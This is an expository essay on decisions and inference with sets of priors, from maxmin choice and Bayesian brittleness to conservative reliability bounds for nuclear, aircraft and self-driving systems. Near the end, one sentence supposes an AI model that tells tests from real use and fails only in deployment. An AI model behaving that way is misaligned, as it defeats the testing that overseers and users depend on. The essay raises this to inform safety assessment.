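A defender of Arrow can answer that "insensitive" overstates what the axiom implies. The probability at which a risk becomes acceptable depends on the options and can be extremely small. Someone who refuses a cent at a one-in-a-trillion risk of death does not violate the axiom if she would accept it at some smaller risk. Someone who would refuse the cent at any risk, however small, has a different problem, because staying at home also carries a risk of death. If any difference in that risk outweighs any number of cents, she must choose between ordinary activities by their risk of death alone.

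The philosopher Orri Stefansson describes a similar intuition about the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Many people doubt that a marginal improvement to an already excellent life could be worth any chance of death. But that axiom is about known probabilities, and maxmin choosers satisfy it even when their priors are point masses. In the example with a sure gain of 1 and a possible loss of 100, the chooser would accept any known probability of the loss below 1/101. She refuses when the loss depends on severity because, for every n, some of her priors give the bad event probability one, not because the loss is too terrible to trade off.

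Monotone continuity can therefore fail because of a person's values or her beliefs, and non-dominated sets involve only her beliefs. Arrow's claim that a late event in the sequence is small by any reasonable standard assumes that her priors agree on this. An analyst may have no basis for such agreement about an unprecedented kind of catastrophe. Each model in a set may put a limit on the damage, even though no single limit holds for all of them.

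Giving up the axiom, however, can make probabilities irrelevant to the decision. Burzoni and colleagues consider a maxmin agent who admits every prior on the interval from 0 to 1, and so values each option at the utility of its worst scenario. This agent sees no more value in a contract that pays 1 in every scenario except the single point 0 than in one that never pays. A developer who reasoned this way could not release anything with even one bad scenario unless withholding it also had one, in which case she would compare only the two worst outcomes.

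No finite record of choices could refute the axiom, because it requires only that *some* event in the sequence be small enough. On a finite scenario space it holds automatically, since shrinking events with no scenario in common must eventually be empty. These are good reasons not to use it to test which priors an analyst may admit. But a failure is still worth investigating, because it means that the priors in the set share no bound that falls to zero as events become more remote. The analyst should be able to say whether she believes that or has only left out a constraint that all her models share.

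### Comparing outcomes instead of averages

Burzoni and colleagues define the *quasi-sure ordering*, in which Y is at least as good as X if, under every prior in the set, Y's outcome is at least as good as X's with probability one. The ordering uses no averages, so probabilities matter only in determining which events are polar. In the developer's example, a free safeguard is quasi-surely at least as good as none, but the ordering does not rank release against withholding. If B gave the failure a probability of one in a trillion, release would be better under both priors and the unanimity rule would favour it, but the quasi-sure ordering would still not rank the two options.

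The ordering ranks so few options that it works better as a minimum standard that other preferences should respect. Even so, a single agent sometimes cannot respect it fully. In the model with uncertain volatility, Burzoni and colleagues find that no agent with suitably continuous preferences strictly values every gain on a non-polar event. Such an agent's valuations would give a linear functional that is positive on all of those gains, and none exists. They therefore describe the market with many maxmin agents, each with a different range of volatilities, so that every such gain matters to at least one of them.

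### Events of probability zero that still affect choice

An expected-utility maximiser ignores events of probability zero when making choices. Siniscalchi calls an event *implausible* if a person would refuse even the smallest loss in exchange for any gain on that event, however large. Under his theory, implausible events have a prior probability of zero but can still break ties between options.

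His example is a car manufacturer in the early 2000s that can research battery-powered cars, fuel-cell cars, or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology is viable. If research costs anything, the firm does none, however large the potential profit. If a subsidy covers the full cost, the firm prefers researching either technology to doing nothing, because it gains if the technology unexpectedly works.

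The firm also has beliefs about what would follow from a surprise. To represent them, Siniscalchi considers sequences of priors that give every event the firm might observe a small positive probability and whose conditional probabilities approach the firm's own. The firm prefers one option to another if the first eventually has higher expected utility along every such sequence. Suppose batteries and fuel cells would be equally profitable. If learning that one works would make the firm certain that the other does not, some sequences make batteries much more likely to work and others favour fuel cells, so the firm cannot rank the two. Suppose instead that the firm would be certain that batteries work if it learned that fuel cells do, but would give fuel cells a probability of 1/2 if it learned that batteries work. The ratio of batteries' probability of success to fuel cells' then approaches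 2 along every sequence, so the firm prefers to research batteries.

These preferences give up completeness and part of the usual continuity. Siniscalchi proves that, in a precise sense, they depart from expected utility no more than is needed to identify a person's beliefs after such surprises. If a developer considers a failure implausible, these preferences would justify accepting a free safeguard and planning what to do if the failure occurs, but not paying even a cent for the safeguard. The maxmin developer, with one prior at zero and another at 1/100, would pay almost 5.

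## Learning from evidence when priors disagree about what is possible

Siniscalchi's car manufacturer has beliefs ready for an event to which its prior gives probability zero. Bayes' rule supplies no such beliefs. It turns a prior P into a *posterior*, the probability measure held after seeing evidence E, by division:

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Conditioning a prior P on evidence E requires dividing by P(E), which is impossible if P(E) = 0. Someone with a set of priors usually conditions each prior separately and then takes the highest and lowest results, so she needs a policy for any prior under which her evidence had probability zero.

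### When a null event happens

Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities offers two policies for updating on evidence with lower probability zero, which De Cooman and Zaffalon compare in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. Under *natural extension*, the new bounds are vacuous, which means 0 and 1 for any event that the evidence leaves open. Under *regular extension*, the analyst drops every prior that gave the evidence probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. If all the priors gave it zero, regular extension is vacuous too.

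*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) uses the example of a coin that always lands the same way, though nobody knows which way. For each p from 0 to 1, one prior gives probability p to heads on both of two tosses and 1 − p to tails on both. Suppose the first toss lands heads. Regular extension drops the prior with p = 0. Every other prior now gives probability 1 to heads on the second toss, so the lower and upper bounds on that probability are both 1. Natural extension gives bounds of 0 and 1, because the lower probability of heads on the first toss was zero. The prior with p = 0 doesn't constrain what follows heads, so natural extension allows any probability for the second toss, including certainty of tails.

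Natural extension looks too cautious here. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) gives the usual reason for dropping a prior: if it gave probability zero to something that happened, it must be at least partly incorrect. But that reason fails on a continuum, where every exact reading has probability zero. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two jointly normal variables, where learning the exact value of the first still leaves a usable normal distribution for the second.

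Regular extension also treats zero very differently from almost zero. Suppose three reviewers assign probabilities of 0, one in a trillion and one in a hundred to a failure, which then happens. Regular extension discards the first reviewer's prior but keeps the second's on an equal footing with the third's, although the third reviewer thought the failure ten billion times as likely. This is because Bayes' rule reweights the hypotheses within each prior, but not the priors themselves. A prior over the priors would reweight them, but it would also bring back a single averaged measure.

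### When forecasts merge

If no prior excluded the evidence, enough of it may end the disagreement. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a condition under which it does. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the theorem for two priors, P and Q, over endless sequences of observations. After each observation, P and Q each imply a forecast of the whole remaining sequence. The *total variation distance* between these forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, this distance converges to zero with Q-probability one.

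The proof uses the likelihood ratio. Let Zₙ be the density of Q with respect to P for the first n observations. Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, it also has a density Z for the whole sequence, and Zₙ is the average of Z under P, given the first n observations. As n grows, Zₙ converges to Z, which is positive with Q-probability one. Reweighting P's forecast by Z/Zₙ gives Q's forecast, and this weight approaches 1.

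Without absolute continuity, people may never agree. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin has a 0.30 chance of landing heads, and another is certain the chance is 0.75. Both treat the tosses as independent, so no record of past tosses changes either forecast, and their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45. Their forecasts for the whole future stay at the maximum distance of 1 because the priors are mutually singular.

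Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, cover the cases in between. Any prior P splits into two parts,

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ and Q are mutually singular. Suppose that both people see the same growing body of evidence, that it eventually settles every event, and that Q never gives zero to finite evidence that P considers possible. Then P gives probability δ to merging and probability 1 − δ to *polarization*, in which the distance rises to 1. A permanent moderate disagreement has probability zero.

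For example, suppose Q assigns probability 1 to a 0.3 coin, while P assigns probability 1/2 each to a 0.3 coin and a 0.7 coin. Here δ = 1/2. If the real coin is the 0.3 coin, P's posterior concentrates on it and the forecasts merge. If it is the 0.7 coin, P's posterior concentrates on that coin while Q's stays the same. In both cases, the person who holds Q is certain that the forecasts will merge, because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

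Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rational people with the same evidence need not converge. They see no reason for rationality to require absolute continuity, since on a large scenario space no measure dominates all the others and nothing singles out one as the reference. The philosopher John Earman has suggested that agreement about which hypotheses get probability zero may help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to assuming the agreement in question.

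The theorem also applies to a panel that pools its opinions by averaging its priors. The average of ten reviewers' priors dominates each of them, so each reviewer can be certain that the average's forecasts will merge with hers, even if she expects to disagree with some colleagues forever. If the set of priors is non-dominated, no single prior's forecasts are certain to merge with those of every member. A single prior may still predict well over short periods. For example, under the uniform mixture of coins, the forecast for the next toss converges to the true bias, although the mixture's forecast for the whole future stays at distance 1 from the true coin's.

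Even when merging is certain, it can be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic and an optimist with equivalent priors, who initially gave heads probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9 respectively. With a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the distance between them fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. With 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average distance was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. Agreement took longest when heads was a rare event, with a probability below 0.4%, because the optimist's prior puts so little weight on such low probabilities.

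The evidence may also fail to settle the question. Suppose every test a developer reports is a pass, and two reviewers wonder whether the system always passes or the developer hides the failures. Every report would be a pass under either explanation, so the reports never change the probability each reviewer assigns to them. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, finds that when people are unsure of the evidence itself, their opinions still merge for some kinds of uncertain evidence but not in general.

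### Sets that do not learn

Even if every two priors in a set merge, the set as a whole may never narrow. A *Beta prior* for the unknown probability of harm has two positive parameters, a and b, which work like a memory of a harmful trials and b harmless ones. After n real trials, k of them harmful, the probability of harm in the next trial is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

After 1,000 harmless trials, the Beta prior with a = b = 1 gives a probability of 1/1,002 that the next trial causes harm, while the prior with a = 1,000,000 and b = 1 still gives 0.999. For any record, we can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like by choosing a large enough a, or as close to 0 by choosing a large enough b. An analyst who admits all Beta priors therefore has bounds of 0 and 1 both before and after any amount of data, which statisticians call *inertia*.

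The problem arises even though the priors agree about what is possible. All Beta priors induce equivalent measures over sequences of trials, so one measure dominates them all and the predictions of any two merge as trials accumulate. But however long the record is, it barely changes the predictions of some priors in the set.

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*, from 1996, avoids inertia by fixing the sum a + b at a constant s. For trials with two outcomes, the bounds on the probability of harm in the next trial are

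k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

The bounds on the probability of harm start at 0 and 1, which represents ignorance, and move closer together as n grows. With s = 2 and 1,000 harmless trials, the upper probability of harm is 2/1,002, or about 0.002. One harmful trial after that would move the bounds to 1/1,003 and 3/1,003. Reaching an upper probability of 10⁻⁷ would take almost 20 million harmless trials with no harmful ones. Engineers who use conservative Bayesian inference constrain the priors in other ways.

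De Cooman and Zaffalon note that this model needs regular extension. A harmless first trial has lower probability zero, because a can be almost as large as s, so natural extension would leave the bounds vacuous after such a trial. Someone also has to choose s, which sets the speed of learning, and assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, because the data do not supply either.

### How a tiny change to a model can reverse its conclusions

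A Beta prior leaves one number unknown. When the whole shape of a distribution is unknown, an estimate of its tail can be badly wrong even if everything else looks right. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a statistician who fits a normal model to data that are not normal. With enough data, she learns the correct mean and standard deviation, but her probability for a value at least six standard deviations from the mean can be too low by a factor of about 14 million. She would soon see from the data that a distribution this extreme was not normal, but she might miss one with a normal-looking centre and moderately fat tails.

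Two theorems make the worry precise for a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold, and data recorded to a finite precision δ.

- The first theorem requires that no distribution in the statistician's model put much probability on a very small interval, and most common continuous models meet this condition. Choose any error α, however small. If δ is small enough, models within α of hers can give posterior values as far apart as the lowest and highest values that her own prior allows. This holds for every data set of every size.
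- The second theorem drops the requirement of closeness and fixes finitely many features of the prior instead, such as the distribution of the unknown mean and variance. Under similarly weak conditions, the posterior values again span the full range.

In one example, the data consist of a single observation at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original model gives a posterior mean of 0.5. A second model differs only in that the density in a narrow interval around 0.5 is multiplied by 10⁻⁹, except in the few versions of the model that put almost all their probability near 1. The interval is so narrow that the total variation distance between the two models is tiny. But the observation falls in that interval, where only the exceptional versions keep their original density, so the posterior mean jumps to almost 1.

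A neighbourhood in total variation distance on a continuum is also non-dominated, however small it is. For every exact value x, it contains a distribution that moves a little probability onto x, so the counting argument from the jamming machine applies. Weak compactness does not prevent brittleness, as *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) points out.

Owhadi and colleagues argue that we cannot learn from data without accepting some brittleness. In one of their examples, prior knowledge alone gives an upper bound of 1/2 on the probability of exceeding 0.75. They then require every distribution in the class to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. With α = 1, the data are equally likely under every distribution, so we learn nothing and the bound stays at 1/2. With very precise data, the bound rises to 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α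 = 10, regardless of the number of observations. If the tolerance applies to each observation separately, the bound worsens with more data. At a factor of 1.1 per observation, it is 0.87 after 10 observations and above 0.9999 after 50.

Critics can object that nobody would hold these worst-case priors, because they have to be built around the data after seeing it. Owhadi and colleagues reply that every analysis of worst-case posteriors builds priors this way, so the objection would rule out the whole method. They accept that robustness can be measured in other ways, and the statistician Michael Evans writes in a review that the result depends on the measure used and on the class of priors.

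A better reply concerns the measure of distance. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that small changes to the prior or to the logarithm of the likelihood cause proportionately small changes in the posterior, although the sensitivity grows as the data become more informative. The gap in the example is small in total variation but large on the logarithmic scale, because multiplying a density by 10⁻⁹ changes its logarithm by about 21. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) reports that researchers have used a result of this kind to bound the error of posteriors computed with a generative neural network.

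The precision of the data also matters. Owhadi and colleagues agree that inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) describes brittleness as arising in the limit of infinitely fine data. A formula in the brittleness paper gives a level of precision that is sufficient for brittleness. In an example where the prior fixes the distribution of the unknown mean, one observation recorded to about one part in a million guarantees that the upper bound on that mean rises from 1/2 to at least 0.9. If the prior fixes the distribution of the first five moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to X⁵), the same guarantee requires a precision of about 10⁻²³, which no instrument has. Brittleness may still occur with coarser data, but the formula does not establish it.

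Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, called these challenges to Bayesian inference unanswered. Later stability results answer them for an analyst who can bound the ratio between her likelihoods and the true ones, but if she can say only that her model is close to the truth in total variation, she still has no useful bound.

### Evidence that widens the interval

Owhadi and colleagues describe brittleness as an extreme form of *dilation*, in which the bounds on an event's probability widen whatever the evidence turns out to be. Nielsen and Stewart give a simple example with two priors and a coin. One reviewer gives a hidden flaw probability 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the flaw. A bet pays 1 if the coin lands heads and the flaw exists, or tails and the flaw does not.

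Before the toss, both reviewers assign probability 1/2 to the bet paying. If the coin lands heads, the bet pays only if the flaw exists, so their probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Either way, the reviewers go from agreeing exactly to holding probabilities that span the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

Some philosophers regard dilation as a reason to reject sets of priors. In this case the widening is easy to defend, because the reviewers disagreed about the flaw all along and the unknown toss hid their disagreement. But dilation still causes a problem for decisions. A maxmin chooser who holds both priors prefers the bet, worth 0.5, to a sure 0.4. She knows that once she sees the coin, she will value the bet at 0.1 and sell it for 0.4. She would therefore pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin, even though looking is free.

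### Rectangular sets of priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider solve this by enlarging the set until it is *rectangular*, which means it contains every prior made by combining, or *pasting*, an admissible belief about the next step with admissible beliefs about what follows each outcome. In the example, the probability that the bet pays can be 0.1 or 0.9 after heads, and likewise after tails. Pasting 0.1 after heads with 0.1 after tails produces a new prior under which the bet pays with probability 0.1. The chooser now values the bet at 0.1 from the start, takes the 0.4, and has no reason to avoid the coin.

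Making the set consistent means giving up something both reviewers were certain of, that the coin and the flaw were unrelated. Under the new prior, the flaw has probability 0.1 if the coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails. Pasting can be reasonable where conditions might change between steps. For example, with the two safeguards whose failure rates swap at mid-year, pasting the two regimes adds the switch.

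Epstein and Ji use the same idea in continuous time. They specify the range of drift and volatility at every moment after every history, including histories that some priors exclude. The initial model therefore already includes beliefs after a surprise, so updating does not require dividing by a zero probability. The volatility band behind G-expectation also has this structure because volatility can switch at any time, which a set of constant volatilities does not allow.

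However, a fixed band does not change with evidence, so a band of 10% to 20% stays the same even after ten years at a steady 15%. Epstein and Ji let the range depend on the history, but the analyst then has to decide how the range should change with the data.

Preferences are also only partly consistent over time when priors are not equivalent. If one plan will quasi-surely be at least as good as another tomorrow, it is at least as good today, but the same does not hold for strict preferences. The bystander who is indifferent to a free ticket that pays out on a failure may turn it down, then wish he had it when the failure occurs. Epstein and Ji expect that at least one of the plans that look best at the start will usually still look best after such events, but they have confirmed this only in an example.

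### Infra-Bayesian updating

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel keep the original priors and change what an update records. They introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for learning agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. Each member of an agent's set of beliefs is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure whose total may be less than 1 and b is a constant. An action with utility f has the value

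min [m(f) + b]

where m(f) is the sum of the utilities weighted by m, and the minimum runs over all the pairs. When the agent observes something, it keeps the part of m that fits the observation. It adds to b the utility that m assigned to the branches that did not occur.

Suppose the chooser planned to keep the bet, and the coin lands heads. The tails branch would have contributed 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 under the first reviewer's prior and 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05 under the second's.

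| Action after heads | First reviewer's prior | Second reviewer's prior | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bet | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sell it for 0.4 | 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

She keeps the bet, as planned, even without the added prior that linked the coin to the flaw. Kosoy and Appel also rescale the results so that a sure utility of 0.4 is worth 0.4 again. Here that means subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.5, which makes the bet worth 0.9.

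A prior that gave the observation probability zero stays in the calculation. Its m becomes zero, but its b still contains the expected utility from the other branches. It therefore gives every available action the same value, so it can only cap the minimum. If that cap is lower than every value from the other priors, all the actions tie, and the rescaling fails because it would divide by zero.

The update also depends on utilities in branches that did not happen, so two people with the same priors and the same evidence can reach different results if their utilities in those branches differ. A regulator that updated this way after a failed safety test would first have to state how much it would have valued a pass.

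## Bounds on failure probability that engineers compute over many priors

Engineers who assess nuclear shutdown systems and aircraft software learn from a set of priors in a simpler way. They apply Bayes' rule to every prior that fits what they are prepared to assert, and report the least favourable result. The sets are usually infinite and often non-dominated, but the worst-case prior tends to put all its probability on two or three points.

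### Stating only what you can defend

This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Its developers include Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Xingyu Zhao, several of them at the Centre for Software Reliability in London.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for the system's failure rate, and few assessors can justify one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Nobody gets such feedback about software that almost never fails. Assessors often choose a prior for convenience, which matters little when data are plentiful but can strongly affect the conclusion when few or no failures have been recorded.

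A conservative assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The analyst updates them on the test record and looks for the prior that gives the worst value of the quantity the assessor wants to know.

### Systems that may be perfect

One useful partial belief is that a system might have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace their interest in this possibility to the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to call it faultless. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 *demands*, or occasions on which the system has to act. The secondary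 system is hard-wired and much simpler. An engineer could plausibly argue that its design has no faults, though a regulator would hardly accept that as certain.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a system *possibly perfect*. A perfect system will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates, and the assessor assigns a probability that the system is perfect.

Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands may fail together more often than once in a million, because a demand that defeats one is probably hard and so more likely to defeat the other. But whether the second channel is perfect, meaning that it never fails, does not depend on which demand arrives. So if the first channel fails with probability p and the second is imperfect with probability r, both fail on a given demand with probability at most p × r. With p = 1/1,000 and r = 1/10, that is one in 10,000.

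The multiplication is valid only for known values of p and r. Suppose an assessor thinks the plant's engineering was equally likely to be good, with p = 0.0001 and r = 0.01, or poor, with p = 0.01 and r = 0.5. Averaging the two products gives 0.0025, about twice the product of her average p and her average r.

### The worst case after 1,000 clean tests

Suppose a system is perfect with probability at least θ, and we assume nothing else about its failure rate. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, how likely is it to fail on the next demand?

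Suppose first that the rest of the prior sits at a single value, so that the system is perfect with probability θ and otherwise fails each demand with probability q. A perfect system passes all the tests for certain, and an imperfect one passes them with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure on the next demand is

(1 − θ) q (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰]

If q is large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If q is tiny, the fault hardly matters on one demand. The worst value lies in between. To find it, write s for 1,000q, replace (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ by its close approximation e⁻ˢ, and set the derivative to zero. This gives

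s = 1 + [(1 − θ)/θ] e⁻ˢ

and the worst-case probability of failure is then (s − 1)/1,000. For θ = 0.9 the solution is s = 1.039, and for θ = 0.5 it is 1.278.

Spreading the remaining probability over many failure rates cannot produce a worse case than putting it all on one. Strigini and Povyakalo prove this by replacing the spread with a single failure rate, chosen so that the clean record is exactly as probable as before. By Hölder's inequality, this replacement cannot raise the probability of passing both the past tests and the future demands. Dividing that probability by the unchanged probability of the record gives the chance of surviving the future demands given the record, so this chance cannot rise either. Raising the probability of perfection above θ can only improve the chance of survival, so the worst prior gives perfection a probability of exactly θ.

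| Probability of perfection (θ) | Worst q for the next demand | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand | Worst-case chance of any failure in the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00104 | 0.00004 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.00128 | 0.0003 | 0.17 |
| 0 | Close to 1 | 1 | 1 |

When θ = 0, the factor (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ cancels and the formula reduces to q, which can be as close to 1 as we like. The assessor then learns nothing from the tests, as with the set of all Beta priors. Any positive θ prevents this, because a clean record is at least as likely under a failure rate of zero as under any other rate. The posterior probability that the failure rate is zero is therefore at least θ, whatever the rest of the prior is.

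The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests. With θ = 0.9, it reaches 10⁻⁷ after about 393,000 clean tests, compared with almost 20 million under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. The belief in perfection reduces the number of tests needed.

The priors in this calculation form a non-dominated set. For every failure rate q above zero, some prior in the set gives probability 1 − θ to exactly q, so the counting argument from the jamming machine applies. No upper bound below 1 on the failure rate holds quasi-surely, which is why engineers report a worst-case average instead. They do not need quasi-sure analysis to compute it, because a single measure dominates the priors' predictions for a finite record of tests.

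### Pessimism that turns into optimism

With θ = 0.9, the worst q for the next 1,000 demands together is 0.0007, which is lower than the worst q for the next demand alone. Each question has its own worst case, as with G-expectation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who finds the worst prior for one question and reuses it for another will err towards optimism.

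A prior that is pessimistic before the tests can have the same effect. Suppose an assessor gives the system a 0.9 probability of being perfect and, if it is imperfect, considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before testing, her probability of failure on the first demand is 0.05, about 500 times higher than under the worst-case prior. After 1,000 clean tests, it is about one in nine million, roughly 350 times lower than under the worst-case prior. She expected an imperfect system to fail almost at once, so she takes the clean record as overwhelming evidence of perfection.

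Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how strong an assumption a full uniform prior is. Their conservative assessor accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. To be about 99% sure that the system will survive its next 46 demands, someone with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free tests, while the conservative assessor needs 46,861. As she states probabilities for finer ranges, her answer approaches the one from the full uniform prior. But with any finite number of ranges, her set of priors stays non-dominated, because she has not said where the probability lies within each range.

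### What a single failure does

If the system fails even once, it is not perfect, and θ no longer lowers the bound. The remaining probability can then lie near q = 1, so the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand returns to 1, however many demands the system passes before or after the failure.

Strigini and Povyakalo accept that this looks fragile but consider it an advantage. When a product with a reputation for being faultless fails, its operator normally takes it out of service, and the engineers have to fix it or find a new argument. The old argument no longer applies in either case.

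The result also depends on the zero being exact. Suppose the assessor puts her 0.9 on a failure rate of one in a million instead of zero. After 1,000 passes, the bound is still about 0.00004. But after 1,000 passes and one failure, it is about 0.004 instead of 1, because a system that fails once in a million demands could still have failed during the tests. To get this lower bound, she has to rule out a failure rate of zero. If she allows her 0.9 to lie anywhere from zero to one in a million, the worst-case prior puts it at zero and the bound returns to 1. Salako and Muhammad explain that a useful bound after a failure requires strong evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

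### Miles on the road

Self-driving cars do fail, so Zhao and colleagues use a prior belief that still applies after failures are observed. They assume a probability θ that the fatal accident rate for self-driving cars is at most a hundredth of the rate for human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. They also assume that the self-driving rate cannot be lower than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can burst in any car.

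To be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. In the worst case, the cars that miss this target are only just worse than human drivers. With θ = 0.9, she starts with odds of 9 to 1, so a record without fatalities must be about 2.1 times as likely for cars that meet the target as for those that miss it, which takes 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, she starts with odds of 1 to 9, so the record must be 171 times as likely, which takes 476 million miles. The figure in a well-known RAND study, which used classical statistics and no prior, was 275 million miles.

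Conservative inference can therefore require less testing than a method that ignores prior knowledge. But with these beliefs, no amount of test driving would support a claim that the cars are more than 100 times as safe as humans, because the assessor never said how likely that was.

Fatalities steeply increase the number of miles the assessor needs. With θ = 0.9 and a single fatality, she needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate below 4.12 per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. With 43 fatalities and a target of 8.72 per billion miles, she needs 79 billion, about 12 times as many as under the uniform prior.

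### Where the belief in perfection comes from

The whole method depends on θ, and someone who cannot justify a full prior may not be able to justify "90% likely to be perfect" either.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence that a product is fault-free. The same team may have built similar products that proved faultless, or its verification methods may have a record of catching a known share of faults. Both are limited because nobody can know that a past product was faultless, only that it has run for a long time without trouble. They therefore also allow a belief in "quasi-fault-freeness", which assigns the probability to a failure rate slightly above zero. They acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available.

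The belief that a system may be perfect is most valuable over long periods. If a system is perfect with probability 0.9, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving *any* number of demands, even without testing. For aircraft, regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the life of a fleet, which they usually express as about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence in faultless software would formally meet the requirement that no failure is expected, but that people would still object if the other 10% meant a 1% chance of disaster on each flight. Engineers therefore also need evidence about the case where the software has faults.

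In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) argue that early in a system's life, a reasonable bound on the accident rate is much higher than the figure regulators have accepted, and depends heavily on the probability that the accepted claim is wrong. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent example of an accepted claim that proved wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system has at most 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, and has "fall-back" evidence that even if this is wrong, the rate is at most 10⁻⁵. The expected rate could be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the accepted figure, almost entirely because of the 1% doubt. Accident-free operation gradually reduces that doubt, and better fall-back evidence lowers the bound from the first day.

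### The assumption that tests resemble use

All these bounds assume that the tests are independent and that the system fails at the same rate in use as in tests. The bounds depend more on these assumptions than on any choice of prior.

If 1% of real demands are of a kind the tests never include, an imperfect system could pass every test and fail on all of those demands. With θ = 0.9, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, about 25 times the earlier bound, and further tests of the same kind never reduce it. If the system could distinguish tests from real use, as some AI models can, and failed only in real use, the bound would be 0.1.

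Zhao and colleagues analyze a milder version, in which a company has tested its cars for 69 million miles without a failure in one city and wants to deploy them in another. The assessor has some confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for the cars.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further clean miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
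| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds more than a quarter of the original mileage to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the company would have to drive more than twice as far in the second city as it did in the first. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the first city increase the requirement. This happens because the worst-case prior puts the remaining 20% on the possibility that the cars are almost perfect in the first city and just miss the target in the second. A very long clean record in the first city is more likely under that possibility than under any other, so each extra clean mile makes it more probable.

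Correlated tests cause a similar problem. If 1,000 tests come in batches of ten that always pass or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the bound for θ = 0.9 rises from 0.00004 to 0.0004. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives worst-case priors for tests that may depend on one another, and Salako and Muhammad cite results indicating that even small departures from independence can have a large effect.

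### The sharpest bounds that the assumptions allow

Conservative Bayesian inference needs a model of testing, but *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) sets up the worst-case calculation for any system that engineers only partly understand. An *admissible scenario* combines a way the system might respond to its inputs with a probability measure for those inputs, and the combination must fit the stated assumptions. The highest and lowest probabilities of failure across all admissible scenarios are the bounds. They are the sharpest available, because any tighter bound would rule out a scenario that the assumptions allow.

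The engineer compares both bounds with the highest acceptable probability of failure and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Safe*, if the upper bound is no higher than the acceptable level.
- *Unsafe*, if the lower bound is above it.
- *Undecided*, if the acceptable level lies between the bounds.

This is close to the unanimity rule, with a verdict of "undecided" when the scenarios disagree. An engineer can see from an undecided verdict that she needs more information, which a single averaged probability would not show.

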